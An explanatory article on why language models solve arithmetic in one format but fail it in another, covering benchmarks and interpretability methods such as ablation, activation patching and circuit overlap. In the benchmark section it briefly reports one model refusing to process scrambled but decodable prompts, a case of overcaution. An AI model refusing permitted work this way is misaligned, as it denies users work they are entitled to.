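# Why Language Models Solve a Problem in One Format and Fail It in Another: Distinct Circuits or One Shared Circuit in Different Activation States

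## Background: format-dependent failures and how a model's internals are studied

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes solve a problem in one written form and fail the same problem in another. Researchers call this format sensitivity, and arithmetic gives the plainest cases. Here is one sum in four formats:

- digits: `44 + 22 =`
- number words: `forty-four plus twenty-two equals`
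- a short story: `Ana has 44 marbles. Her brother gives her 22 more. The number of marbles Ana has is`
- Python code: `print(44 + 22)  # prints`

These versions are equivalent because they share the operation (addition), the operands (44 and 22) and the answer (66). The format is whatever else varies, such as notation, language, story, code or the layout of a chat. Changing the format can sometimes change the answer. Seven divided by two is 3.5 in ordinary arithmetic but 3 under Python's whole-number division, so Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the whole-number rule to all three of their formats (symbols, code and word problems). Equivalent versions can also differ in how easy they are to read, since a reader of the story has to work out that a gift of marbles calls for addition.

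Suppose a model correctly answers 66 when an arithmetic problem is written in digits but gets it wrong when the same problem is written in words. The model may use a different circuit for each format, or it may use one circuit that activates too weakly or receives the wrong inputs when the problem is in words. Either could produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which is happening.

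### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or groups of digits from a fixed vocabulary. A problem's format affects which tokens the model receives. Meta's openly released Llama-3 models have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "44" is one token while "forty-four" takes several. Models can also split the same number differently. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) show in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that GPT-4o splits 922,436.38 into groups of up to three digits, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gives every digit its own token.

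A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream. Later layers can use what an earlier layer added unless one of them cancels it.

Layers contain two types of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At the "=" sign, for instance, a head can pick out the position of "22" and copy information from it. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time, and each consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron compares the residual stream *x* with a pattern *k* that it acquired in training, and produces a single number, its activation:

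*a* = σ(*x* · *k*)

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function. The neuron then multiplies a second vector *v*, also fixed since training, by this activation and adds the product *a v* to the residual stream. The whole block outputs the sum *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … over all its neurons. Only the activations change from one prompt to the next. A neuron that pushes the model towards "66" is therefore present whatever the format, but it may be more or less active when the addition problem is written in words.

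The model converts the residual stream at the last token of the prompt (the final position) into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. After `44 + 22 =`, a model that can add gives its highest logit to "66".

### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with 14,336 MLP neurons, for a total of about 459,000 neurons. It also has about a thousand attention heads. Most of these components contribute little to any particular sum. A circuit is a small set of components, sometimes including the connections between them, that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a set of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) stresses that this is an operational definition, meaning that the circuit researchers find depends partly on how they search and score. A circuit's activation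 state is the set of its components' activations on one input, and the same circuit can be in quite different states on two prompts.

Ablation is the simplest way to test whether a component matters. Researchers replace the component's activation with an uninformative value and measure how much the model's performance drops. Replacing it with zero can do more damage than losing the information alone would, because later layers may never have received a zero from that component. Many researchers prefer to use the component's average activation over a large set of other prompts.

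Activation patching replaces an activation with a specific value instead of a neutral one. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) switch the operator between plus and minus, which gives pairs such as `44 + 22 =` and `44 - 22 =`.

1. Run the model on `44 + 22 =` and save every activation. At the final position, record the logit of "66" minus the logit of "22". Say it is +6.
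2. Run the model on `44 - 22 =` and record the same difference. Now "22" is the right answer, and the difference is, say, −4.
3. Run `44 - 22 =` again, but at one chosen component overwrite the activation with the value saved in step 1. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the difference once more. If it comes out at +1, the patch has closed 5 of the 10 points between the two runs, an effect of 0.5.

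An effect near 1 means this component's activation is enough to turn the subtraction answer into the addition answer. An effect near 0 means the patch made almost no difference. Patching in the other direction, by copying the minus-sign activation into the plus-sign run, tests whether the addition answer depends on that component. A component can pass one test and fail the other, for instance when a second component can do the same job.

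The choice of prompts limits which components patching can identify. Both prompts above contain 44 and 22, so a component that carries only the operands may have nearly the same activation in each, and patching it would change little. One could find that component by changing an operand and keeping the sign the same.

Patching 459,000 neurons one at a time over hundreds of prompts is slow, so researchers often start with attribution patching. This method multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. It estimates the effect of patching each component, for all components at once, but treats the model as if it were linear over the size of the change. Naganna and colleagues used it to select 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then reranked them with real patching.

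### How researchers first measured format sensitivity

The early measurements used GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) added eight variations of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and tested 25 models on them. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.25% on the originals to 85.58% on the variations, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 73.62% to 61.19%. People who took the same test did slightly better on the variations than on the originals.

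Most of those variations change the numbers, add an operation, insert a distracting sentence or delete a necessary fact, so they are not equivalent to the original in the sense used here. Only the rephrasing variation keeps the problem the same, and models performed relatively well on it.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the test with the same reasoning steps. Accuracy differed between the best and worst versions by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, both small open models. Changing the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. GPT-4o's average drop from the original questions was negligible. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65%. Of the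 25 models, 21 scored unusually high on the original questions compared with the refilled ones, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the originals had leaked into training data. If so, some of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from models having memorized the original text.

### How much remains in stronger models

By 2026 this particular test had lost much of its bite. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, reports 96.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on GSM-Symbolic and 94.3% on a version with one more clause per problem. (Ni's figures for other models need caution. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 75.7% on the main set and 85.5% on the version with the extra clause, which looks more like a fault in the evaluation than a fact about the model.)

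Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They rewrote problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, including reversing words, interleaving two problems letter by letter, and snaking the text through a grid. For all but the simplest rewriting, the prompt included the rule for undoing it. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two of the open models lost 47% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. These rewritings are much stranger than number words and add a decoding task to the original problem, so the small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini are good evidence of robustness. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, likewise found that ordinary rewording and layout changes had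 little effect on OpenAI's older o4-mini.

In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points in commercial frontier models as well as open ones. Reddy and colleagues wrote the same arithmetic problems in 20 other numeral scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai, and accuracy fell by 66–87% on average for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The same models could usually convert the unfamiliar numerals into ordinary digits when that was the whole task, so failure to recognize the symbols explains only part of the loss. Adding a table of digit correspondences to the prompt helped most. Programs that write formal proofs show some of this too. In *MathAdv* (2026), most provers solved a theorem's original statement and failed an equivalent restatement more often than the reverse, though the counts were small.

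Format may matter most when a problem is near the limit of what a model can do, which would reconcile these findings. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026) presents the same matrix as LaTeX, a Python-style list or a table. The strongest models did equally well with all three formats, and the weakest failed the 4×4 problems in all three. The notation affected only mid-level models, on 5×5 matrices.

### The format of the answer is a separate matter

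A prompt can dictate the format of the answer as well as set the format of the problem, and an accuracy score easily mixes up the effects of the two. In *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), accuracy across 140 combinations of model, task and prompt wrapper had a correlation of 0.825 with the share of answers that the scoring program could read. When the wrapper required JSON, a notation of labelled fields meant for software, Microsoft's Phi-4 usually put a code-block marker before its answer. The scoring program could read 2.8% of those answers and marked 0.7% correct, so the score is very little evidence of how well Phi-4 does mathematics.

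Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested models on the same 100 hard competition problems and varied only the answer format. Models reasoned freely, filled in a long JSON form as they went, or covered the same points as the form in ordinary prose. The prose condition matters because asking for JSON also makes the instructions longer and more demanding, which alone might hurt performance.

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON form |
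|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from the limit on output length, which cut off 49% of its JSON responses. When the limit was four times as high, its accuracy reached 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one. Both models recovered most of the lost accuracy (about 80% and 87%) when they could reason before filling in the form.

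Fan concludes that formatting and reasoning compete for a limited capacity, and that Sonnet has capacity to spare. That fits the pattern, but "capacity" is hard to define, since Haiku and Sonnet do equally well when they reason freely. Fan points to the length of their solutions. On problems both models solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku needed 665. The Sonnet result is also less reliable than it looks in the table. When Fan later repeated a JSON run that had scored 93%, Sonnet scored 60% and then 63%. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers, which an outsider cannot check. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that chance could explain.

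A model that fails under a JSON instruction may still have read the problem correctly and been able to solve it. Some of the failures in the numeral-script results may also come from difficulty writing the output, because Reddy and colleagues had to adjust their sampling settings to help models write the rarer numerals.

### Which models researchers can open up

Ablation and patching require access to a model's weights and activations, which the companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini do not give outsiders. Internal studies therefore use open models, and the ones studied are fairly small. De Varda and colleagues examined 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Naganna and colleagues examined three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. These models mostly answer without written reasoning. Naganna and colleagues built every prompt so that the answer is a single token at the final position.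 The model therefore has to do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers, where researchers can study it with patching.

Under these conditions, the median accuracy of the 13 models drops from 87.4% in digits to 36.4% in English number words. Unlike these models, a model that reasons in writing can first restate "forty-four plus twenty-two" as 44 + 22 and then calculate in the format it handles best. Findings from one-token answers in an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore explain little of the format sensitivity that remains in GPT-5.4.

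## The competing explanations and the evidence each predicts

### From three possibilities to two

Researchers first asked this question about a model that succeeds. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this to a circuit of attention heads that finds the repeated name and suppresses it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added sentences such as "Mary was happy", so that both names repeat and the trick should stop working. The model still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. They saw three possibilities: the model reuses the same components, the same components behave differently, or entirely different components take over. (They found the same heads at work, with some extra connections.)

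Later studies examined failures. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked why models that accept both text and images count words in a list better than objects in a picture. They examined separately whether two circuits consist of the same components and whether they do the same job. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared prompts that state a task with prompts that only show examples of it, and tested whether the same attention heads are less active when a prompt fails. By July 2026, Naganna and colleagues were asking whether failures across formats come from distinct arithmetic circuits or from different activation states of a shared one.

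It makes sense to drop one of the three possibilities when explaining failures. If a model solves a sum in digits but gets it wrong in words, something inside it must behave differently, so "the same components doing the same thing" can't describe the whole model. But the other two explanations don't specify where the difference lies, and each could be right about part of the model. For example, a model could read digits and words with different components and then add the numbers with the same ones.

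### Three explanations

The model may have a separate circuit for each format, one of which works less well. To check that their methods could detect separate circuits, Makou and colleagues built a case where they certainly exist. They trained small transformers on prompts that open with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model must copy its answer from earlier in the prompt, and after the other, it must recall the answer from a memorized table. In six of the trained models, ablating the attention heads in three of the four layers broke copying but left recall intact, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. If digits and number words have separate circuits, it should be possible to break either one without breaking the other.

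Alternatively, one circuit serves both formats and is in a bad state when the problem is in words. This can happen in three ways:

- The circuit is too weakly active. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that has to name the producer of the "Bluesmobile", a Dodge, and names the film *The Blues Brothers* instead. They suggest that the signal for "name the producer" was too weak to overcome free association.
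- It receives the wrong values. A circuit that gets 44 and 20 instead of 44 and 22 can add perfectly well and still answer 64.
- A competing circuit outweighs it. When the examples in the prompt include "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model can take the task to be naming a product's country, and it answers "America" for the Bluesmobile.

The remaining explanation is that each format has its own components for reading the problem, which feed a shared core that works out the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found roughly this arrangement when they compared text and image tasks, including sums such as "56 + 14" written on a white image. They divided each circuit by position in the prompt: the data (the text or image), the question, and the final position. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. Yet the parts that handle the question and produce the answer could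 be swapped between the two circuits with little loss of performance, while the parts that handle the data could not.

These explanations can be true together. If a shared core fails because the model processed the wording badly, it is also a shared circuit in a bad state, and locating the failure shows where a repair would have to go. The answer can also differ from one stage to the next. Yang and colleagues found heads that represent the task whether the prompt gives instructions or examples, but they cite earlier work finding that another task signal, the function vector, comes from mostly different heads in the two cases.

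### What to measure, and what each explanation predicts

Overlap is the number of components or connections that two circuits share, divided by the number in either:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This number falls quickly. Two circuits of equal size with half their components in common have an overlap of only one third.

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains after researchers ablate everything outside a circuit. Let *m* be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Then

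faithfulness = (*m*<sub>circuit</sub> − *m*<sub>ablated</sub>) / (*m*<sub>full</sub> − *m*<sub>ablated</sub>)

where *m*<sub>ablated</sub> comes from a run with every component ablated. Cross-format faithfulness takes a circuit found in one format and tests it on prompts in another. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used it on sums such as `2 * 1 + 3` and "two times one plus three". Only the list of connections crosses from one format to the other in this test. Every activation still comes from a prompt in the format under test.

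Amplification multiplies the activations already in the target run, which failed on the problem in words. Copying instead replaces them with activations from a donor run, which solved the problem in digits. The last row of the table concerns engagement, which is how much a circuit contributes to the model's output on a given problem.

| Test | Separate circuits | One circuit, too weak | One circuit, wrong values | One circuit, outweighed | Separate reading, shared core |
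|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Low wherever the cut-off lies | Can look low, because weak components miss the cut-off | High | High, plus competing components in the failing format | Low in early layers, high in late ones |
| Cross-format faithfulness | Low in both directions | Moderate to high | High on solved problems | High on solved problems | Low for whole circuits, high for the late part |
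| Ablating the shared part | Little effect, since little is shared | Hurts both formats | Hurts both formats | Hurts both formats | Hurts both formats |
| Copying activations from a solved run | Can repair the answer if the copied components write it directly | Repairs | Repairs if the donor has the same operands | Repairs if the copied signal beats the competitor | Repairs when copied into the core |
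| Amplifying the shared part | Little effect | Repairs | Strengthens the wrong answer | Repairs once strong enough | Repairs only if the core already has the right values |
| Success problem by problem | Follows the words circuit, whatever the digit circuit does | Rises with engagement | Follows the values; engagement can be high on failures | Follows the shared circuit's lead over its competitor | Follows how well the numbers and operation reach the core |

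Real results rarely fit one column this neatly. Cross-format faithfulness is often high in one direction and low in the other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found this one-way result in 86 of them. The paper suggests that one circuit may contain the other and do more, or that the two may be distinct and partly overlap. In arithmetic, if the words circuit consists of the shared core plus some extra components for reading, we would expect it to work on digits too, and the digit circuit to fail on words.

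High faithfulness can also be an artefact of ablation. Nainani and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 2.59 for the original circuit on the version of the John-and-Mary prompt with two extra mentions of Mary, so the circuit apparently did the task far better than the whole model. Ablating the rest of the model had cut the paths through which the repeated "Mary" would have caused confusion, leaving the circuit to detect only the repeated "John" and suppress it. A digit circuit might likewise do well on word problems under ablation because a competing mechanism has been removed.

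It is also hard to identify which components a model uses in a format it fails. If a model almost never gets the right answer in words, a measure based on the right answer picks out components that would help produce that answer, which may not be the ones the model is using. De Varda and colleagues therefore score each component by how much it favours the model's own answer, right or wrong. As a result, a circuit that confidently adds 44 and 20 can count as fully engaged even if that is not the problem it was given.

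The copying test also needs controls. Naganna and colleagues copy activations from a solved run of the same sum and from one with different operands, and they also patch a random set of neurons of the same size. If activations from 31 + 15 could repair 44 + 22, they would be acting as a general switch that turns the circuit on. If only a run with the same operands works, the copied activations must carry something specific to the sum, possibly the answer itself.

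### How a weakly active circuit can look like a separate one

Attribution patching scores a component by multiplying the change in its activation between two prompts, such as `44 + 22 =` and `44 - 22 =`, by the gradient. De Varda and colleagues average these scores over many problems and call the top 1% of MLP neurons the circuit. A neuron therefore needs both a large change in activation and a large gradient to be in the circuit.

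In a hypothetical MLP block with five neurons, all have zero activation on the minus-sign prompt, so each neuron's change in activation equals its activation on the plus-sign prompt. Each neuron's score is its contribution to the logit for "66", and the circuit is the three neurons with the highest scores.

| Neuron | Gradient | Activation in digits | Score in digits | Activation in words | Score in words |
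|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

The digit circuit is A, B and C, and the words circuit is C, D and E. They share one neuron out of five, an overlap of 0.2. The circuits look mostly separate because A and B rank below D and E in words, although they still push weakly towards 66 there. If the rest of the model pushes some wrong answer by 1.0 in both formats, the model gets 66 in digits, where the five scores add up to 1.25, but fails in words, where they add up to 0.77.

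Now take a second model that is identical in digits but in which A and B are completely silent in words. Its words circuit is also C, D and E, so its overlap is also 0.2, and it also fails. Other tests give these results in words:

| Test in words | A and B weakly active | A and B silent |
|---|---|---|
| Total push towards 66 | 0.77, fails | 0.59, fails |
| Ablate A and B | Falls to 0.59 | Stays at 0.59 |
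| Copy A and B from the digit run | 1.49, solved | 1.49, solved |
| Amplify A and B five times | 1.49, solved | 0.59, fails |

Amplification distinguishes the two models, and ablation does too, though less sharply. Copying activations does not, because the weights that connect A and B to "66" are the same in both models, so setting these neurons to 1.0 produces the answer whether or not they normally contribute when the problem is written in words. A successful transfer is therefore weaker evidence for a shared circuit than it appears, at least when the copied neurons are near the output.

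A looser cut-off would also help distinguish the two models. If every neuron that scores above 0.05 counts, the overlap rises to 0.6 in the model where A and B are weak and stays at 0.2 in the model where they are silent. Comparing activity across many problems would help as well. If the other neurons stay constant, the model where A and B are weak solves a word problem whenever both rise above about 0.46, so their activity would predict success.

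Amplification also has a weakness, because boosting any neuron that favours 66 will eventually produce 66. Tripling D and E, for example, would also repair the failing run. The result is stronger evidence when the boost stays within the neurons' natural range, as it does for A and B, which need only about half the activation they reach when the problem is in digits. Yang and colleagues combined the two tests. They replaced the task heads' activations on failed prompts with averages from solved prompts, then scaled these up, which repaired some of the failures. Averaging removes the individual answers, so the heads supply information about which task to do, not the solution itself.

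The example also depends on the neurons weakening by different amounts. If the activations of all five fell to a fifth of their values on digits, their ranking would stay the same and a top-three rule would select the same circuit. A rule that drops every component whose effect is below a fixed threshold could miss the whole circuit.

Something similar happens in real models. Makou and colleagues extracted separate circuits for common and rarer words from models that copy sequences of words, then ranked the connections by a second method. Connections found in only one circuit typically ranked at or beyond the cut-off, with a median rank of 1.1 to 3.3 times the cut-off rank, depending on the model. For connections found in every circuit, the median was well within the cut-off, at 0.39 to 0.50 times its rank. Small differences between the prompts could easily determine which borderline connections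 were included in a circuit.

In de Varda and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the average overlap between the digit and English circuits was 0.145, so only about a quarter of each circuit's neurons were also in the other. Engagement of the digit circuit still predicted which English problems a model would solve, and the relationship held when they replaced the attribution estimate with actual patching. They concluded that the formats draw on a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees. That interpretation is reasonable, so low overlap without a second test is weak evidence that the formats use distinct circuits.

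### How sharp the distinction is

A model uses the same weights on every input, so calling its circuits for digits and words "distinct" can only mean that different components have a causal effect on the answer, and these effects come in degrees. In the toy model with weak neurons, A and B supply 0.18 of the 0.77 push in words, or 23%. If their activation were 0.02 instead of 0.2, they would supply 3%. At zero, the model with a weak shared circuit becomes the model with separate circuits, but there is no threshold between the two before that point. One could even describe the inactive A and B as a shared circuit that is switched off.

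Whether two formats appear to share a circuit also depends on the unit of comparison. The five toy neurons all belong to one MLP block, so the overlap is 1 when comparing blocks but 0.2 when comparing neurons. In GPT-2 small, Nainani and colleagues found that the circuits for their altered prompts shared 100% of their heads with the original circuit, but 92% and 85% of their connections. Naganna and colleagues compare MLP neurons at the final position, from layer 16 up in Llama-3-8B. They don't compare the attention heads that carry the operands to that position, so even a clear finding of shared neurons would leave open whether each format has its own way of delivering the numbers.

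Finer units don't settle the matter either, because two circuits can share components but compute different things, or compute the same thing with different components. Makou and colleagues point to earlier work in which one attention head kept its general role across prompt templates while carrying different internal signals. The text and image circuits of Nikankin and colleagues perform the same function at the question and final positions with largely different components. Kisako and colleagues note that a few shared connections may account for much of the circuits' performance, in which case counting connections understates how much two circuits depend on each other.

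Finding a single circuit that works for both formats also does not establish that they share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit from the mixture. It had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. The circuits extracted from each task alone failed almost completely on the other, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The method had merged two mechanisms into one circuit, and it could do the same with a mixture of digit and word problems.

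The word problems that a model solves may provide the most useful evidence. If ablating the digit circuit's neurons makes the model fail these problems, and ablating an equally large random set does not, the model was relying on those neurons for word problems too, however weakly they were active on the problems it failed. If the model still solves them, it has another way to add in words. Ablation measures how much of the success depends on the digit circuit, so researchers can report that amount without first deciding how much would make it "the same" circuit.

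## How circuits are compared, and when a difference is real

To find the digit circuit before ablating it, researchers score every component or connection on digit problems and keep those with the highest scores. They then repeat the search on number words and compare the two sets. Their choices during this process can make the same model appear to have one circuit or two.

### Scoring the components

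Take the two prompts from the patching example, `44 + 22 =` and `44 - 22 =`. Let *m* be the logit of "66" minus the logit of "22". Let *a* be a neuron's activation on the plus-sign prompt and *a′* its activation on the minus-sign prompt. Attribution patching gives the neuron the score

score = (*a* − *a′*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

The gradient ∂*m*/∂*a* is the rate at which *m* changes as the activation *a* changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every neuron. The method scores a connection between two components by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

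This linear estimate can be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimates for individual connections with the effects measured by real patching and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The estimates also tended to be about twice the measured effects. The method still recovers most of the components in circuits that researchers had found by hand, so its rankings are more useful than its individual scores.

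Gradients of zero cause a worse problem. Suppose *m* rises by 4 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The activation is 0 on the minus-sign prompt and 2 on the plus-sign prompt, so actual patching would measure an effect of 4. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the neuron scores 0 and is dropped from the circuit. Using the gradient at 0, which is 4, gives a score of 8.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, a technique known as integrated gradients:

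score = (*a* − *a′*) · (1/*T*) Σ ∂*m*/∂*a*, measured at *x′* + (*k*/*T*)(*x* − *x′*) for *k* = 0, 1, …, *T* − 1

*x* and *x′* are the token vectors of the two prompts, so the points between them are blends that match no real text. If the neuron's activation changes evenly with the blend, five steps put it at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradients there are 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, which average 2.4, and the score is 4.8. More steps would bring it closer to 4. Hanna and colleagues chose five, which keeps the method fast however many components the model has.

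Rai and colleagues built circuits from the top 5% of connections, using either integrated gradients or plain attribution patching, and tested them on the kind of prompt they came from. With integrated gradients, all 69 faithfulness scores were above 0.3, and the median was 0.90. With plain attribution patching, 17 of 59 scores were below 0.3, including four that were zero or negative. Comparing circuits with such low scores across formats would reveal very little, since they don't explain the model's behaviour even in their own format.

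### Choosing what to keep

Kisako and colleagues used three rules to select circuits from the same scores: keep the top 2.5% of connections, the top 5%, or the smallest set with a faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task. The choice of rule affected which circuits seemed to transfer. Under the 2.5% rule, the circuit for spelling out `2 * 1 + 3` as "two times one plus three" also did reasonably well at calculating the answer. This transfer weakened when they kept only the smallest faithful set. Spelling out a sum probably needs fewer than 2.5% of the connections, in which case the 2.5% rule also kept connections unrelated to spelling.

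Other methods prune the model instead of ranking its parts. Makou and colleagues used one called ACDC, which starts with the whole model and tests one connection at a time. It replaces the value the connection carries with the value from an altered prompt, and permanently removes the connection if the model's output barely changes. The result can depend on the order of testing. If either of two connections can do the same job, ACDC may remove the one it tests first and then have to keep the other.

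Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested this on GPT-2 with the John-and-Mary task. They shuffled the order in which ACDC visits the attention heads within each layer and changed nothing else. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits, only 174 appeared in all of them.

### What counts as high or low

Overlap runs from 0 to 1 on paper, but neither end is realistic. If two circuits each contain a fraction *f* of the model's connections, chosen at random, their expected overlap is about

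*f* / (2 − *f*)

Two random circuits that each contain 5% of the connections have an expected overlap of 0.026, the same value that Rai and colleagues report for random sets. They also split the prompts for a single variant into two halves and extracted a circuit from each. These circuits had an overlap of only 0.58, although the task and format were the same. An overlap of 0.5 between two formats is therefore close to the most we could expect from this method.

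The same formula gives a chance overlap of about 0.005 for the top 1% of neurons. De Varda and colleagues found an overlap of 0.145 between digit and English circuits, which is low in absolute terms but nearly 30 times the chance level. A difference in circuit size also limits overlap. If one circuit has half as many parts as the other, their overlap can't exceed 0.5, even when the larger contains all of the smaller.

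Cross-format faithfulness also needs a baseline, because even the words circuit *W* may not reach a faithfulness of 1 on word problems. Rai and colleagues therefore subtract the digit circuit *D*'s faithfulness on word problems from *W*'s. They count a transfer as failed only if this shortfall, F(*W*, words) − F(*D*, words), is larger than the noise. They estimated the noise by repeatedly redrawing the test prompts at random and measuring how much the score changed. It was 1.3 to 3.1 points (one point is 0.01 of faithfulness) for arithmetic and up to 21.9 for other tasks.

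The noise reached about 122 points for one variant, which they left out. The full model scored almost the same there as the fully ablated model, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula was close to zero. This is a serious problem for studying format failures, because a model that usually gets word problems wrong may hardly favour the right answer. Cross-format faithfulness then becomes unstable in the cases where it would be most interesting.

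### Variants whose circuits do not transfer

Rai and colleagues used this test to check whether a model can solve variants of one task with different mechanisms. They compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The variants differed in wording, the kind of names used, or complexity, such as adding three numbers instead of two.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
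|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that fail both ways are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them, one for each model, compare prompts about John and Mary with prompts about "Person X" and "Person Y". This result is fairly convincing because replacing names with letters had the same effect in all three models. Another three pairs involve a list of eight objects in boxes, where the question is about either the last box or an earlier one. These failures vary widely in size. The circuit for the third box fell 54 points short on questions about the last box, but the circuit for the last box fell only 5.9 points short on questions about the fourth, barely above the noise level of 5.3.

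One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last-box circuit scored 0.93. The last-box circuit also performed well on first-box questions, but that alone doesn't show that it contains the first-box circuit. Ablating only the connections that the first-box circuit lacks would help test this. If the last-box circuit does contain the first-box circuit, the ablation should harm answers about the last box and leave answers about the first intact.

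Circuits can also transfer better in one direction than the other because they differ in size. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, Makou and colleagues found that circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached 71.7% on rarer ones. The rarer-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. Rai and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every circuit the same number of connections.

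Their arithmetic results come from Llama alone, because the other two models failed the accuracy requirement. The comparison closest to a change of format is between `10 + 50 =` and "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". On the question version, the circuit from the symbolic version scored 1.00 and the question's own circuit scored 0.97. On the symbolic version, the question's circuit scored 0.90 and the symbolic version's own circuit scored 0.93. Each circuit did about as well as the one it replaced, although their overlap was only 0.35. Llama solved at least 97% of the problems in both versions, and the numbers were always written in digits. The result shows that phrasing the operation in words doesn't require a separate circuit, but not whether the same is true for number words or when the model fails.

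Kisako and colleagues did use number words, in sums with three terms. The circuits for symbols and words overlapped relatively highly and worked or failed on much the same set of other tasks. The circuit for calculating `2 * 1 + 3` was much less similar to the one for writing the same expression out in words. In these models, the task affected the circuit more than the notation did. Their Llama model correctly answered 96.0% of the sums in symbols and 85.2% in words, so this again mostly compares cases where the model succeeds.

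The John-and-Mary circuit that outperformed its own model shows why good transfer also needs checking. Nainani and colleagues found that the full model's preference for "Mary" weakened with each extra mention of her, while the original circuit's held up much better:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| One more "Mary" | 2.12 | 2.72 |
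| Two more | 1.23 | 3.17 |

They traced much of this to one attention head whose output determines which name later heads ignore. In the full model, the head split its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John", but in the isolated circuit it attended almost entirely to "John". A transfer test that measured only the circuit's accuracy would have missed the full model's difficulty.

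### Different circuits that do the same work

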